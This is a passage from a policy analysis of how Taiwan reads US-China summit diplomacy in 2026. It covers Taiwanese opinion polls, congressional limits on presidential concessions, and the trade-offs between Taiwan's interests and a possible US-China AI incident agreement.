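Taipei also compares the American and Chinese accounts of meetings between Trump and Xi. After the Busan meeting, Trump said that Taiwan "never came up", and the Chinese foreign ministry's statement did not mention it either, the Taipei Times reported. This was fairly good evidence that the leaders had not discussed Taiwan, since Beijing tends to publicize what Xi says about the island. After the May 2026 summit, Beijing published Xi's warning of "clashes and even conflicts" over Taiwan, but the White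 House account did not mention the subject, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared during the 2026 Trump-Xi Summit*. Bruyas (2026), in *Taiwan left guessing after dueling Trump-Xi readouts*, wondered whether the American silence was a sign of private reassurances or of Washington sidelining Taiwan. Premier Cho Jung-tai said only that Taiwan was "closely monitoring" the situation.

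### What Taipei cannot learn

American officials can tell Taipei what the policy is, but they may not know what Trump will do next. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks he probably must personally approve anything that affects Taiwan policy.

Foreign Minister Lin seemed to know little more than the public about the phone call that Trump promised to President Lai Ching-te. On the day Lin described the American briefings, he also said that the two governments had not consulted about the call and that it was up to Trump to make it, according to the Taipei Times.

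A truthful briefing can also omit important information, as William Rogers's briefing did after Nixon's visit to China in 1972. An official today could give the same briefing whether or not there was a concession to hide.

For this reason, Washington's later actions are better evidence. After the May summit, the Global Taiwan Institute proposed a test. If Trump approved the arms package within a month or two, he had probably delayed it only to smooth the summit; if not, he was more likely to be serious about using it as a bargaining chip. Trump had still not approved the package when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. The test is crude, because a munitions shortage could also prolong the delay, but Taipei can apply it without relying on anyone's account of a private conversation.

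### Why officials say that policy is unchanged

Taiwan's government usually responds to worrying news by saying that American policy has not changed. When Trump called arms sales a negotiating chip, its foreign ministry described them as a commitment under the Taiwan Relations Act and thanked him for approving record amounts, according to DW.

Lai took a firmer tone in a Facebook statement on May 17. He insisted that American policy had not changed and called China "the real source of regional instability". He wrote in Mandarin, but the Global Taiwan Institute thinks he was also addressing Washington, since he used terms that American strategists favor, such as "First Island Chain". Lai thanked the United States for its support but added that Taiwan's sovereignty and peace in the strait were not open to bargaining. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks even this might have provoked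 Trump.

Taiwanese officials have reason to say that American policy is unchanged even if they doubt it. Saying so invites American officials to agree in public, which makes a later change more embarrassing for them. If Taipei announced that Trump had abandoned the Six Assurances, Beijing would quote the announcement, and Washington might find it easier to treat the old commitments as finished. Lai would also antagonize Trump, who decides whether Taiwan gets its Patriot missiles.

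A complaint would hurt Lai at home too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that his party has to keep the United States on its side without strengthening the KMT's argument that DPP rule makes war more likely. If he called Washington unreliable, he would also struggle to explain why voters should pay for tens of billions of dollars in American weapons.

But officials would use the phrase whether they were calm or alarmed, so their less polished answers are better evidence of what they believe. Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi conceded in May that Trump's remarks had "caused some unnecessary concern", and his colleague Francois Wu said in September that guarantees on the arms package "would be best".

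### Trust in the United States and belief in its help

Academia Sinica measures Taiwanese opinion of the United States in an annual survey called American Portrait. The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), a government-funded think tank in Taipei, commissions polls from National Chengchi University. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* covers the 2025 results, and Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* presents a survey of voters from April 2026.

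| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | INDSR | Would the US send forces if China invaded? | 55% yes, 37% expected no aid | Taipei Times |
| Published October 2024 | INDSR | Would the US send troops if China attacked? | 52.6% yes | Taiwan News |
| Mid-March 2025 | Academia Sinica, 1,249 adults | Is the US trustworthy? | 59.6% no | German Marshall Fund |
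| January 20–26, 2026 | Academia Sinica, 1,206 adults | "Do you agree or disagree that the US is a credible country?" | About 34% agreed | Taipei Times |
| April 16–22, 2026 | Brookings authors, 1,195 voters | Is the US a trustworthy ally? | 24% yes | Brookings |
| April 16–22, 2026 | Brookings authors, 1,195 voters | Would the US come to Taiwan's aid if China attacked? | 35% likely, 40% unlikely | Brookings |

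Trump is only part of the reason for the low trust. In Academia Sinica's surveys, the share of people who found the United States credible was as low in late 2023, when Biden was president, as in January 2026.

Trump's return did hurt trust in the United States. Distrust rose by almost 10 percentage points in the year to March 2025, and in Academia Sinica's survey that month 44 percent expected him to be less committed to Taiwan's security than Biden, the Taipei Times reported. His "reciprocal" tariffs cannot explain the March result, because he announced them on April 2, after the interviews had finished. But the German Marshall Fund thinks they were probably a major cause of the damage to America's image, and 81.9 percent called them unreasonable in a Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation poll that April.

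The share of Taiwanese who believe the United States would help in a war seems to have dropped sharply, from more than half in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Some of the drop comes from differences between the surveys. The 2026 Brookings survey counted neutral answers separately, and about 26 percent of respondents gave one. But it asked about "aid", which is easier to expect than troops, so there was probably a real decline as well. Stanford FSI's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* describes a different survey, in which more than half of respondents expected the United States to use force to defend Taiwan. Wu Wen-chin of Academia Sinica cautioned that this result might make public confidence look more stable than it was.

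Some doubt about American promises is reasonable. *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, by Kafura, Jin and colleagues, compares surveys from 2025 and finds that Americans were more cautious than Taiwanese about direct military involvement.

*How people in Taiwan Perceive China's and the U.S.' Influence*, published by the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform in August 2026, reports Asian Barometer results in which 69 percent called American influence on Taiwan positive, compared with 20 percent for China's. But people can like the United States without trusting it to protect them.

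Doubt about American help does not seem to make people less willing to fight. In Academia Sinica's January survey, 58.7 percent said they would resist a Chinese attack "at all costs" if the United States sent no forces, compared with 56.5 percent if it did send forces. This seems to conflict with the Taiwanese government's argument that people will resist more readily if they trust American support. But people answering a hypothetical question on the phone may not know how they would behave in a war.

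### Opinion after the May 2026 summit

INDSR polled 1,127 people from May 28 to 31, two weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and asked them to choose the most important way to protect Taiwan's security and peace in the strait. *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US* (Zhang, 2026) reported that 44.9 percent chose stronger self-reliant defense, 29.7 percent goodwill toward mainland China, and 11.8 percent deeper cooperation with the United States.

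The last figure makes Washington's standing look worse than it is, because respondents had to pick one approach and much of Taiwan's "self-reliant" defense consists of American weapons. In a January survey by Academia Sinica, 69.5 percent supported buying them. Still, in the later poll, taken soon after Trump described Taiwan's weapons as something to bargain with, more than twice as many people put goodwill toward Beijing first as put the United States first.

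The summit convinced some people that relations between Washington and Beijing were improving. *Public sees no easing in pressure from China* (Su, 2026) reports that the share who thought so rose from 7.7 percent in March to 20.2 percent. But only 5.9 percent expected Chinese military pressure on Taiwan to ease, while half thought it would stay the same and 28.4 percent thought it would increase. These answers concern China's behavior, so they cannot show whether Trump's remarks reduced trust in the United States.

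Opinion on talks with Beijing may also have softened. Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026) reports a poll by the National Development Education Fund, a foundation formed by specialists on relations with China. It found that 58 percent rejected the one-China principle as a condition for political negotiations, compared with between 72.4 and 76.9 percent in the four previous surveys. Declining faith in Washington could have contributed to the drop, but so could the KMT chair's visit to Beijing in April.

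### What the parties do with the doubt

In Taiwanese politics, doubt about the United States is called *yimeilun*, or "America skepticism". Some skeptics believe the United States will not defend Taiwan, while others believe its help will draw Taiwan into a war. In INDSR's March 2023 poll, 39 percent agreed that accepting American military aid would lead to war.

Some in the KMT see this skepticism as a reason to get along better with Beijing. KMT lawmaker Weng Hsiao-ling welcomed an April 2026 poll on American protection as a sign that society was moving from "value confrontation" to "risk management". She said the United States would follow its own interests and "may not necessarily protect Taiwan", according to The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026).

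The KMT doubts Trump's promises to Taiwan but gives weight to his criticism of Lai, which seems inconsistent. Its vice chair, Chang Rong-gong, called Trump's Fox News remarks the most serious admonishment of a Taiwanese leader by an American president in 20 years. Chang first published this in a Hong Kong outlet, in the simplified characters that mainland readers use, so the Global Taiwan Institute suspects that it was also meant for Beijing.

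Huang Kuo-chang, chair of the opposition Taiwan People's Party, asked whether Trump had broken with the Six Assurances and urged the foreign ministry to ask the American Institute in Taiwan whether US policy had changed. The opposition could raise these questions publicly because it did not immediately need Trump's goodwill.

The parties' voters differ just as much. In the April survey, 45.3 percent of DPP voters called the United States a trustworthy ally, compared with about 12 percent of Taiwan People's Party voters and 8 percent of KMT voters. Two-thirds of DPP voters expected American help in a war, so many evidently expect help from a country they do not fully trust. Only 26 percent of KMT voters viewed China positively, so their distrust of Washington does not mean they are fond of Beijing.

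These attitudes affect the defense budget. Lai had proposed about $40 billion in special spending, but the legislature passed $25 billion in May. Brookings found that 87 percent of DPP voters and 27.4 percent of KMT voters supported Lai's plan. Supporters were more likely to believe that a bigger budget would deter China. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the weapons would prevent a war, as well as whether Washington can be trusted to deliver them.

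Higher defense spending is slightly less popular in Taiwan when it is presented as an American request. In a January survey by Academia Sinica, 53.5 percent agreed that Taiwan should raise its defense budget to 3 percent of GDP. When the question described an increase "in response to a US request", agreement fell to 49.7 percent and opposition rose from 31.1 to 40 percent.

Voters without a party are the largest group and the least attentive. About 40 percent of them had followed news of the May summit, while more than 70 percent of people who identified with either main camp had, according to Su's report in the Liberty Times. In the Brookings survey, 55 percent of politically attentive people expected American help, compared with 21 percent of inattentive people. So a carefully worded assurance from the foreign ministry may not reach the voters who doubt America most.

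### Making Taiwan expensive to trade away

Taipei cannot veto a deal between Washington and Beijing, but it can try to give the United States more to lose from one. One way is to spend more on defense, as Trump has demanded. Taiwan's defense budget will exceed 3 percent of GDP for the first time in 2027, and Lai has pledged 5 percent by 2030, ABC News reported. On September 23, hours before Xi arrived in Washington, Taiwan's army held a live-fire drill with an armored vehicle developed on the island.

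Higher Taiwanese defense spending makes it harder for an American president to say that Taiwan will not defend itself, but it does not oblige him to sell the weapons. Lin (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit and the Security Situation in the Taiwan Strait*, calls it "undeniably contradictory" for Washington to demand a bigger Taiwanese defense budget while letting China influence American assurances to the island.

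Taiwan also invests in the United States. According to the Taipei Times, the two sides signed an investment memorandum on January 15, 2026, under which Washington set a 15 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods and promised preferential treatment for semiconductors. TSMC is expanding its chip production in Arizona, which gives American politicians and companies a stake in good relations with Taiwan.

Taiwan's strongest protection may be the chips it makes at home, often called its "silicon shield". American AI companies depend on them, so a war or blockade would badly damage an industry that Washington is determined to lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and that OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip.

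Taiwan's chip industry protects it more by influencing Washington than by deterring Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wanted Taiwan long before advanced AI and would want it without the chip factories. Chinese regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips. If China learns to do without Taiwanese chips, it will have less to lose from a war that destroys the factories.

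The usual reply is that Taiwan's chip industry protects it less as production moves abroad. Trump has accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip industry, so he may see dependence on the island as a problem to fix rather than a reason to defend it. He expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. A president who could get enough advanced chips from Arizona would risk less by making concessions on Taiwan.

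That will probably take longer than Trump expects. The Council on Foreign Relations cites shortages of labor and water, and it doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. A chip factory in Arizona also does not replace the many Taiwanese companies that package chips and build servers.

The reply is still right about the direction, so Taipei faces a difficult choice. Keeping its most advanced production at home annoys Trump, whose approval it needs to get weapons, while moving more of it to Arizona wins his goodwill now but gives later presidents less reason to protect the island.

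## How Taiwan's fears limit what American negotiators can offer

Taiwan has no vote on an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Its objections can limit what a president is able to offer only if people with power in Washington take them up.

The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a negotiator plays a *two-level game*. The negotiator bargains with a foreign government but also has to win acceptance at home, from a legislature, an industry or his own officials. Putnam called the range of agreements that people at home would accept the negotiator's *win-set*. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

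A small win-set makes agreement harder, but it can also help a negotiator. An American negotiator who convinces Beijing that Congress would never accept a cut in arms sales may get an AI agreement with fewer concessions. Trump weakened this tactic in May 2026 when he said the arms package "depends on China", because this presented the decision as his to trade.

Putnam's model assumes that somebody at home has to approve the deal, formally or informally. Many concessions on Taiwan need no approval, so Taipei's supporters cannot vote them down and often have to make them embarrassing instead.

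### How an objection travels from Taipei to Washington

The clearest example is from September 2026. Within three days of Xi publicly asking the United States to oppose Taiwan independence, Taipei had objected, the American ambassador to China had restated American policy, and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister had said that Beijing's push had failed, as Focus Taiwan reported.

As Xi arrived, Senator Mitch McConnell and three other Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press for aid and arms sales to Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026). They reminded Rubio that he had said deterring an invasion "must be our top priority". Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for such a lavish welcome.

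Lawmakers also acted before the Beijing summit in May. On May 8 a bipartisan group of senators urged Trump to notify Congress of the $14 billion package (Office of Senator Curtis, *Bipartisan Letter to President Trump on Taiwan*, 2026). Taiwan's legislature had passed its special defense budget that day, and the senators pointed out that most of the money was for American weapons. On May 13 another group told Rubio that there should be no "new declaratory policy on Taiwan" (Office of Senator Bennet, *Bennet and Curtis Lead Bipartisan Letter to Secretary Rubio*, 2026). The next day in Beijing, Rubio told NBC that policy was "unchanged as of today and as of the meeting" (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit in Beijing*, 2026). He said this before the Chinese foreign minister had briefed reporters on the summit.

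So the pressure often comes before any concession. Its effect is hard to measure, because an offer that American officials drop while preparing for a summit never appears in a readout.

The correction took longer after Trump called the arms package a negotiating chip. On May 18 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, accused him of departing from four decades of bipartisan practice (Office of Congressman Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Warns Trump-Xi Taiwan Arms Discussions Threaten Decades of Bipartisan U.S. Support*, 2026). Senators from both parties then proposed a resolution repeating that the United States had not agreed to "prior consultation" with China on arms for Taiwan. The resolution mentioned neither Trump nor the delay (Semafor, *Senators pitch bipartisan affirmation of US-Taiwan ties amid arms sale pause*). That omission probably made it easier for Republicans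 to support. On June 25 an assistant secretary of state told Congress that Trump backed the Six Assurances. Taiwan's supporters had obtained a restatement of the policy, but the arms package was still on hold.

Allies, especially Japan, add to the pressure. Japan's westernmost island is about 110 kilometers from Taiwan, and American forces would need their Japanese bases in a war over the strait. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using force to help an ally. An American president who weakened his commitment to Taiwan would have to justify that to a government that had just tied its own security to the island. The German Marshall Fund thinks the arms delay is already raising doubts among allies in the region.

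Nothing on the public record shows that Tokyo stopped a particular American concession in 2026, but its statements can make Washington's dealings with Beijing harder. Responsible Statecraft argues that Takaichi's remarks had already made Beijing more sensitive when the United States announced its record arms sale a month later.

### What Congress can do

The Taiwan Relations Act gives Congress a share in judging what Taiwan needs, but only the executive branch can send Congress the notice that starts an arms sale. Lawmakers therefore put much of their effort into the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy and spending limits. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so provisions on Taiwan have a far better chance of becoming law there than as separate bills. Brookings' *The Six Assurances to Taiwan Act* counts 124 Taiwan-related bills introduced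 between 2017 and 2023, of which five passed.

Trump signed the 2026 defense act on December 18, 2025. It authorizes $1 billion for security cooperation with Taiwan, more than three times the previous year's amount, according to FAPA's *NDAA Strengthens U.S.–Taiwan Security Ties; Taiwan Non-Discrimination Act Enacted* (2025). In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 12 to approve up to $1 billion again for 2027. The money could pay for training, medical support and joint drone development, according to the Taipei Times' *US House approves Taiwan defense bill* (2026).

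The Senate committee's version would let the Pentagon set up a war reserve stockpile for Taiwan, Taiwan News reported. It would also require a review of how delays in arms sales to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines affect American defense plans in the western Pacific. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

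These provisions help Taiwan, but the president still controls the timing. A law that authorizes money permits spending but does not compel it, and Trump reportedly held back military aid in the summer of 2025. A review could embarrass officials who delay a sale, but it could not make them notify Congress.

### The Six Assurances to Taiwan Act

A bill now in Congress goes further. Krishnamoorthi sponsored the House version, H.R. 3452, which dates from May 2025. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 3208, that November. Under the U.S. Senate's *Six Assurances to Taiwan Act* (2025), the president would have to notify Congress, with his reasons, before he did any of five things:

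- pause or end the supply of defensive arms to Taiwan
- negotiate with Beijing about those arms
- mediate between Taiwan and China over sovereignty
- change the long-standing American position on sovereignty over Taiwan
- press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing

The bill bans none of these actions. After sending the notice, the president would have to wait 30 days, or 60 if he sent it between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer break. He could act sooner only if a resolution of approval became law. If both chambers voted to disapprove, he would have to wait up to 12 more days while deciding whether to veto, and another 10 after a veto. He could then go ahead unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto. Congress could therefore hold up a determined president for about seven weeks at most times of the year and nearly twelve in summer.

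Only the majority and minority leaders in each chamber, or their designees in the Senate, could introduce these resolutions, and the bill prevents a committee from holding one indefinitely. The opposition could therefore at least try to bring a concession on Taiwan to a vote, which it can rarely do with a president's foreign policy.

The bill does not define "pause" or "negotiate", which leaves a president some ways to avoid its requirements. Rubio has already rejected the word "pause" for the $14 billion package, and if the Act had been in force, he could have argued that the White House owed Congress no notice. A president's lawyers could also say that talks like Trump's with Xi in May were just a conversation, not a negotiation.

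The bill also restates the assurances without settling the old argument over their tense. It states that the United States "did not agree to consult" Beijing on arms sales. The Congressional Research Service notes that four of the six statements stay in the past tense and that the review procedure addresses future conduct. In May, Krishnamoorthi described a standing rule against consulting Beijing, which is stronger than his bill's wording.

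The Act would be useful mainly because it would force the president to explain himself. No official document announced or explained the 2026 arms hold. Under the Act, the White House would have had to either justify the hold in writing or officially deny that there was one, and Taipei could have quoted either answer.

Brookings cautiously argues for passing the bill. It considers congressional intervention in Taiwan policy risky because the executive branch's caution has helped keep the peace for 50 years, and it says a law like this would have seemed unwise under earlier presidents. But it thinks Trump's unpredictability makes the risk worth taking. One danger is that a failed vote to disapprove a concession would look like consent, allowing Beijing to say that Congress had considered the concession and let it stand.

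In June 2026 both versions were still in committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 3452 (119th) Bill Overview* and *S. 3208 (119th) Bill Overview*. The Congressional Research Service still described the Act as a proposal in August. If the present Congress does not pass the Act before it ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

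### Five offers in one AI negotiation

Suppose that in 2027 the United States wants to add firm obligations to the AI incident channel, which has no published rules. Each government would have to report a serious AI incident within a day and answer the other's questions about it. Beijing asks what it would get in return. The table compares five offers the United States could make.

| Offer | Value to Beijing | Taipei's likely objection | Who in Washington could block it | Can Washington reverse it? |
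|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay an arms package | High: slower air defenses and influence over timing | It has budgeted for the weapons and needs them | Nobody directly, since Congress cannot send the notice | At any time, but the lost months are gone |
| Say "oppose" about independence | Very high: Beijing could quote it for years | Washington would be siding with Beijing on the outcome | Nobody by existing law, though lawmakers and officials could resist | In one sentence, but Beijing would call it a provocation |
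| Refuse Lai a stopover | Modest: a visible snub | He would lose contact with American supporters | Nobody, since the executive branch decides | Yes, on his next trip |
| Relax chip controls | High: more computing power | China's armed forces would get better AI | Congress, by passing a law | Future sales yes, delivered chips no |
| Hold a technical exchange on AI incidents | Modest: knowledge of how AI systems fail | Little, unless it ignored attacks on Taiwan | Congress, by withholding money | Future meetings yes, disclosed information no |

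The easiest concession for a president to offer is a delay in arms sales to Taiwan. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation analysis of the May summit, Harding (2026) warned that China might seek such delays in return for meetings between officials or for holding off on rare-earth controls. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, cited a Financial Times report that Beijing was already refusing to approve a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, until Trump decided on the arms package.

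But a delay is a poor offer in exchange for a lasting obligation. Beijing knows that Washington could send the notice to Congress the day after China signed, so China would probably agree to report incidents only for as long as the weapons stayed on hold. The arrangement would then collapse when the sale went through, just as tensions rose and both governments might need it.

If Washington said it "opposes" Taiwan independence, it would be making a lasting concession in exchange for a promise that Beijing could suspend, as it suspended nuclear talks in 2024. The Six Assurances to Taiwan Act might require notice of such a change, but a president could call the new wording a clarification that took no position on sovereignty.

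The Trump administration has already refused Lai a stopover, telling him in the summer of 2025 to cancel a planned stop in New York on his way to South America. Brookings notes that two major American newspapers linked this to Trump's wish for a summit with Xi. Lai's office said he had no travel plans at the time, which gave his supporters in Congress less to protest about. Beijing would welcome another refusal, but it is hard to imagine China accepting intrusive questions about its AI systems in return.

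Relaxing chip controls is the offer closest to what Chinese officials have asked for in AI talks. Taipei's interests are mixed, because TSMC could sell more chips but China's armed forces could gain computing power. Resistance is stronger in Washington. During Xi's September visit, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and three colleagues held a press conference to warn against weaker controls, ABC News reported. Republicans also object to helping China compete in AI. The offer might be enough to win the reporting obligation, but it would also speed up the Chinese AI development that makes incidents more likely.

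The technical exchange is the natural place to begin, because each side would give the same kind of information it wanted to receive. Congress could still restrict it, as it has restricted NASA, which since 2011 has needed special clearance to spend money on direct cooperation with China. American agencies would also worry about revealing how to attack their own systems. Taipei would have little reason to object if the exchange covered technical failures and its terms explicitly counted an AI-driven attack on Taiwan as an incident.

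Under existing law, Congress can therefore block the chip offer and the technical exchange more reliably than it can block the three concessions that would hurt Taiwan. An American negotiator who wanted to avoid a fight with Congress might even find it easier to make concessions on Taiwan.

### How strong the limit is

The best evidence for a strong limit is that Trump has not adopted Xi's word "oppose". When Xi pressed for it in September, Trump "did not take the bait", in the German Marshall Fund's words. American officials have also said repeatedly that policy is unchanged. By early June, according to Harding, they included the secretaries of state and defense, the trade representative, the ambassador to China and the director of the American Institute in Taiwan. If Trump then changed the policy, he would be contradicting his own senior officials.

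Practical cooperation has continued too. Wu and Lai reported that in the summer of 2026 the American Institute in Taiwan published a photograph of the American and Taiwanese coast guards on a joint patrol. This surprised a Taiwanese defense specialist because Washington rarely acknowledges such work. In June, members of the House received Han Kuo-yu, the KMT politician who leads Taiwan's legislature, and pledged strong support for the island, according to ABC News' *US Congress welcomes Taiwan's parliamentary leader to Washington* (2026). The opposition, like President Lai, can therefore turn to Taiwan's friends in Congress.

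The best evidence that the limit is weak is the $14 billion package. In May and again in September, senators pressed the administration to release it, without success. Congress has been unable to make the president act even where lawmakers agree. Chalfant interviewed two Republican senators who both favor supplying defensive weapons, despite differing sharply over Taiwan. Rick Scott of Florida supports its independence, while Ron Johnson of Wisconsin calls the idea of going to war with China over it "insane".

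The repeated assurances may also be worth less than they seem. An administration can truthfully say that its policy has not changed while it holds back the weapons that policy is supposed to provide. Harding, who is sympathetic to the administration, conceded that delaying arms as part of a negotiation with China would be a change in policy, whatever officials said. Six months later the delay continued, and Trump had not withdrawn his remark that the arms package depended on China.

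The limit therefore seems to work against public, formal concessions but poorly against inaction. The evidence from 2026 fits this pattern, but it does not prove that fear of Congress stopped Trump from saying "oppose". He may have been saving the word for a better offer, or he may not have cared about it. Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang, a specialist on cross-strait relations at Taiwan's Central Police University, told Wu and Lai that Taiwan was not a core issue for the Trump administration.

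### The argument for accommodation

The limit seems to protect Taiwan, but some American scholars think it prevents a deal that would make everyone else safer. The best-known proposal for such a deal is Charles Glaser's *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), published in the journal International Security. Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. In return, China would settle its disputes in the South and East China Seas peacefully and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

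He argued that Taiwan is the issue most likely to bring two nuclear powers into conflict, and that it matters far more to China than to the security of the United States. In his view, the American commitment also feeds Chinese suspicion and drives military competition, because Beijing has to prepare to fight the United States over what it considers its own territory. Ending the commitment would remove this source of suspicion and competition.

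Glaser preferred a bargain to a unilateral concession because China's aims were uncertain. China could accept his terms if it wanted only Taiwan, but would probably refuse or break them if it wanted to dominate East Asia, so its response would help Washington judge its aims. He recognized that the bargain would harm Taiwan's people and that Beijing might not agree to it.

More recent advocates of restraint usually ask for less. Lyle Goldstein defends Trump's willingness to discuss arms sales with Xi, and Responsible Statecraft called the timing of the December 2025 sale counterproductive. Jennifer Kavanagh and Stephen Wertheim argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that Washington should help Taiwan defend itself while preparing to live with its loss, so that a Chinese attack would not automatically mean a great-power war. Johnson's view is similar. Restrainers who hold this view want to arm Taiwan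 instead of fighting for it, so trading away the weapons would undermine their strategy.

Opponents reply first that concessions would invite more demands. After the Trump administration blocked Lai's New York stop and delayed military aid in 2025, Ely Ratner, a senior defense official under Biden, warned that for Beijing "the hunger will grow with the eating", according to Brookings. In a 2011 article responding to similar proposals, Nancy Bernkopf Tucker and Bonnie Glaser argued that Beijing would see a retreat from Taiwan as weakness and that allies would lose faith in American promises.

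Singleton (2026) makes a second reply, about deterrence, in *Trump plays a dangerous game, bargaining with Taiwan's defense*. He agrees that Trump is right to want to avoid a war but thinks withholding weapons from Taiwan does not make one less likely. If Beijing holds back mainly because it expects heavy losses from an invasion, a weaker Taiwan gives it less reason to wait.

Neither reply is decisive. Charles Glaser's critics assume that Chinese ambitions would grow, which his bargain was supposed to test. But if China took Taiwan and then broke its promises at sea, Washington could not restore the island's freedom, while China could resume its maritime claims at any time. Taiwan's 23 million people, who would lose the most, would have had no say in the test.

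The proposal is even weaker as a way to get cooperation on AI. Glaser asked China for territorial settlements that anyone could observe, whereas promises about AI concern software and procedures that a government can hide. China has so far agreed only to a dialogue and a channel, and nobody in Beijing has offered anything on AI close to what a grand bargain would require. Harding thought after the May summit that such bargains were probably not under consideration anyway.

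### Whether the limit has cost any AI cooperation

The agreements suggest that Washington has not traded Taiwan's interests for Chinese cooperation. It obtained the AI talks, the human-control statement and the incident channel without adopting Xi's wording on independence, and arms sales to Taiwan continued while it obtained the talks and the statement.

American officials may have held back some proposals, such as a duty to report AI incidents or joint testing of dangerous models, because they expected Beijing to raise Taiwan in response. Such decisions would leave little trace. But other obstacles explain the limited results at least as well, including Trump's dislike of AI regulation and Chinese complaints about technology restrictions, both of which would have remained even if Taiwan had been off the agenda.

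The harm has been clearer in adjacent fields. Beijing suspended nuclear talks over U.S. arms sales to Taiwan in 2024, and in May 2026 it was holding up Colby's visit for a related reason. Both cases involved officials whose job is to keep a crisis from becoming a war.

The limit may make AI agreements more durable. If Washington had delayed arms sales to get the incident channel, Beijing would have a reason to close the channel as soon as the sales resumed. A channel that both sides keep because they fear accidents is more likely to stay open during a confrontation over Taiwan.
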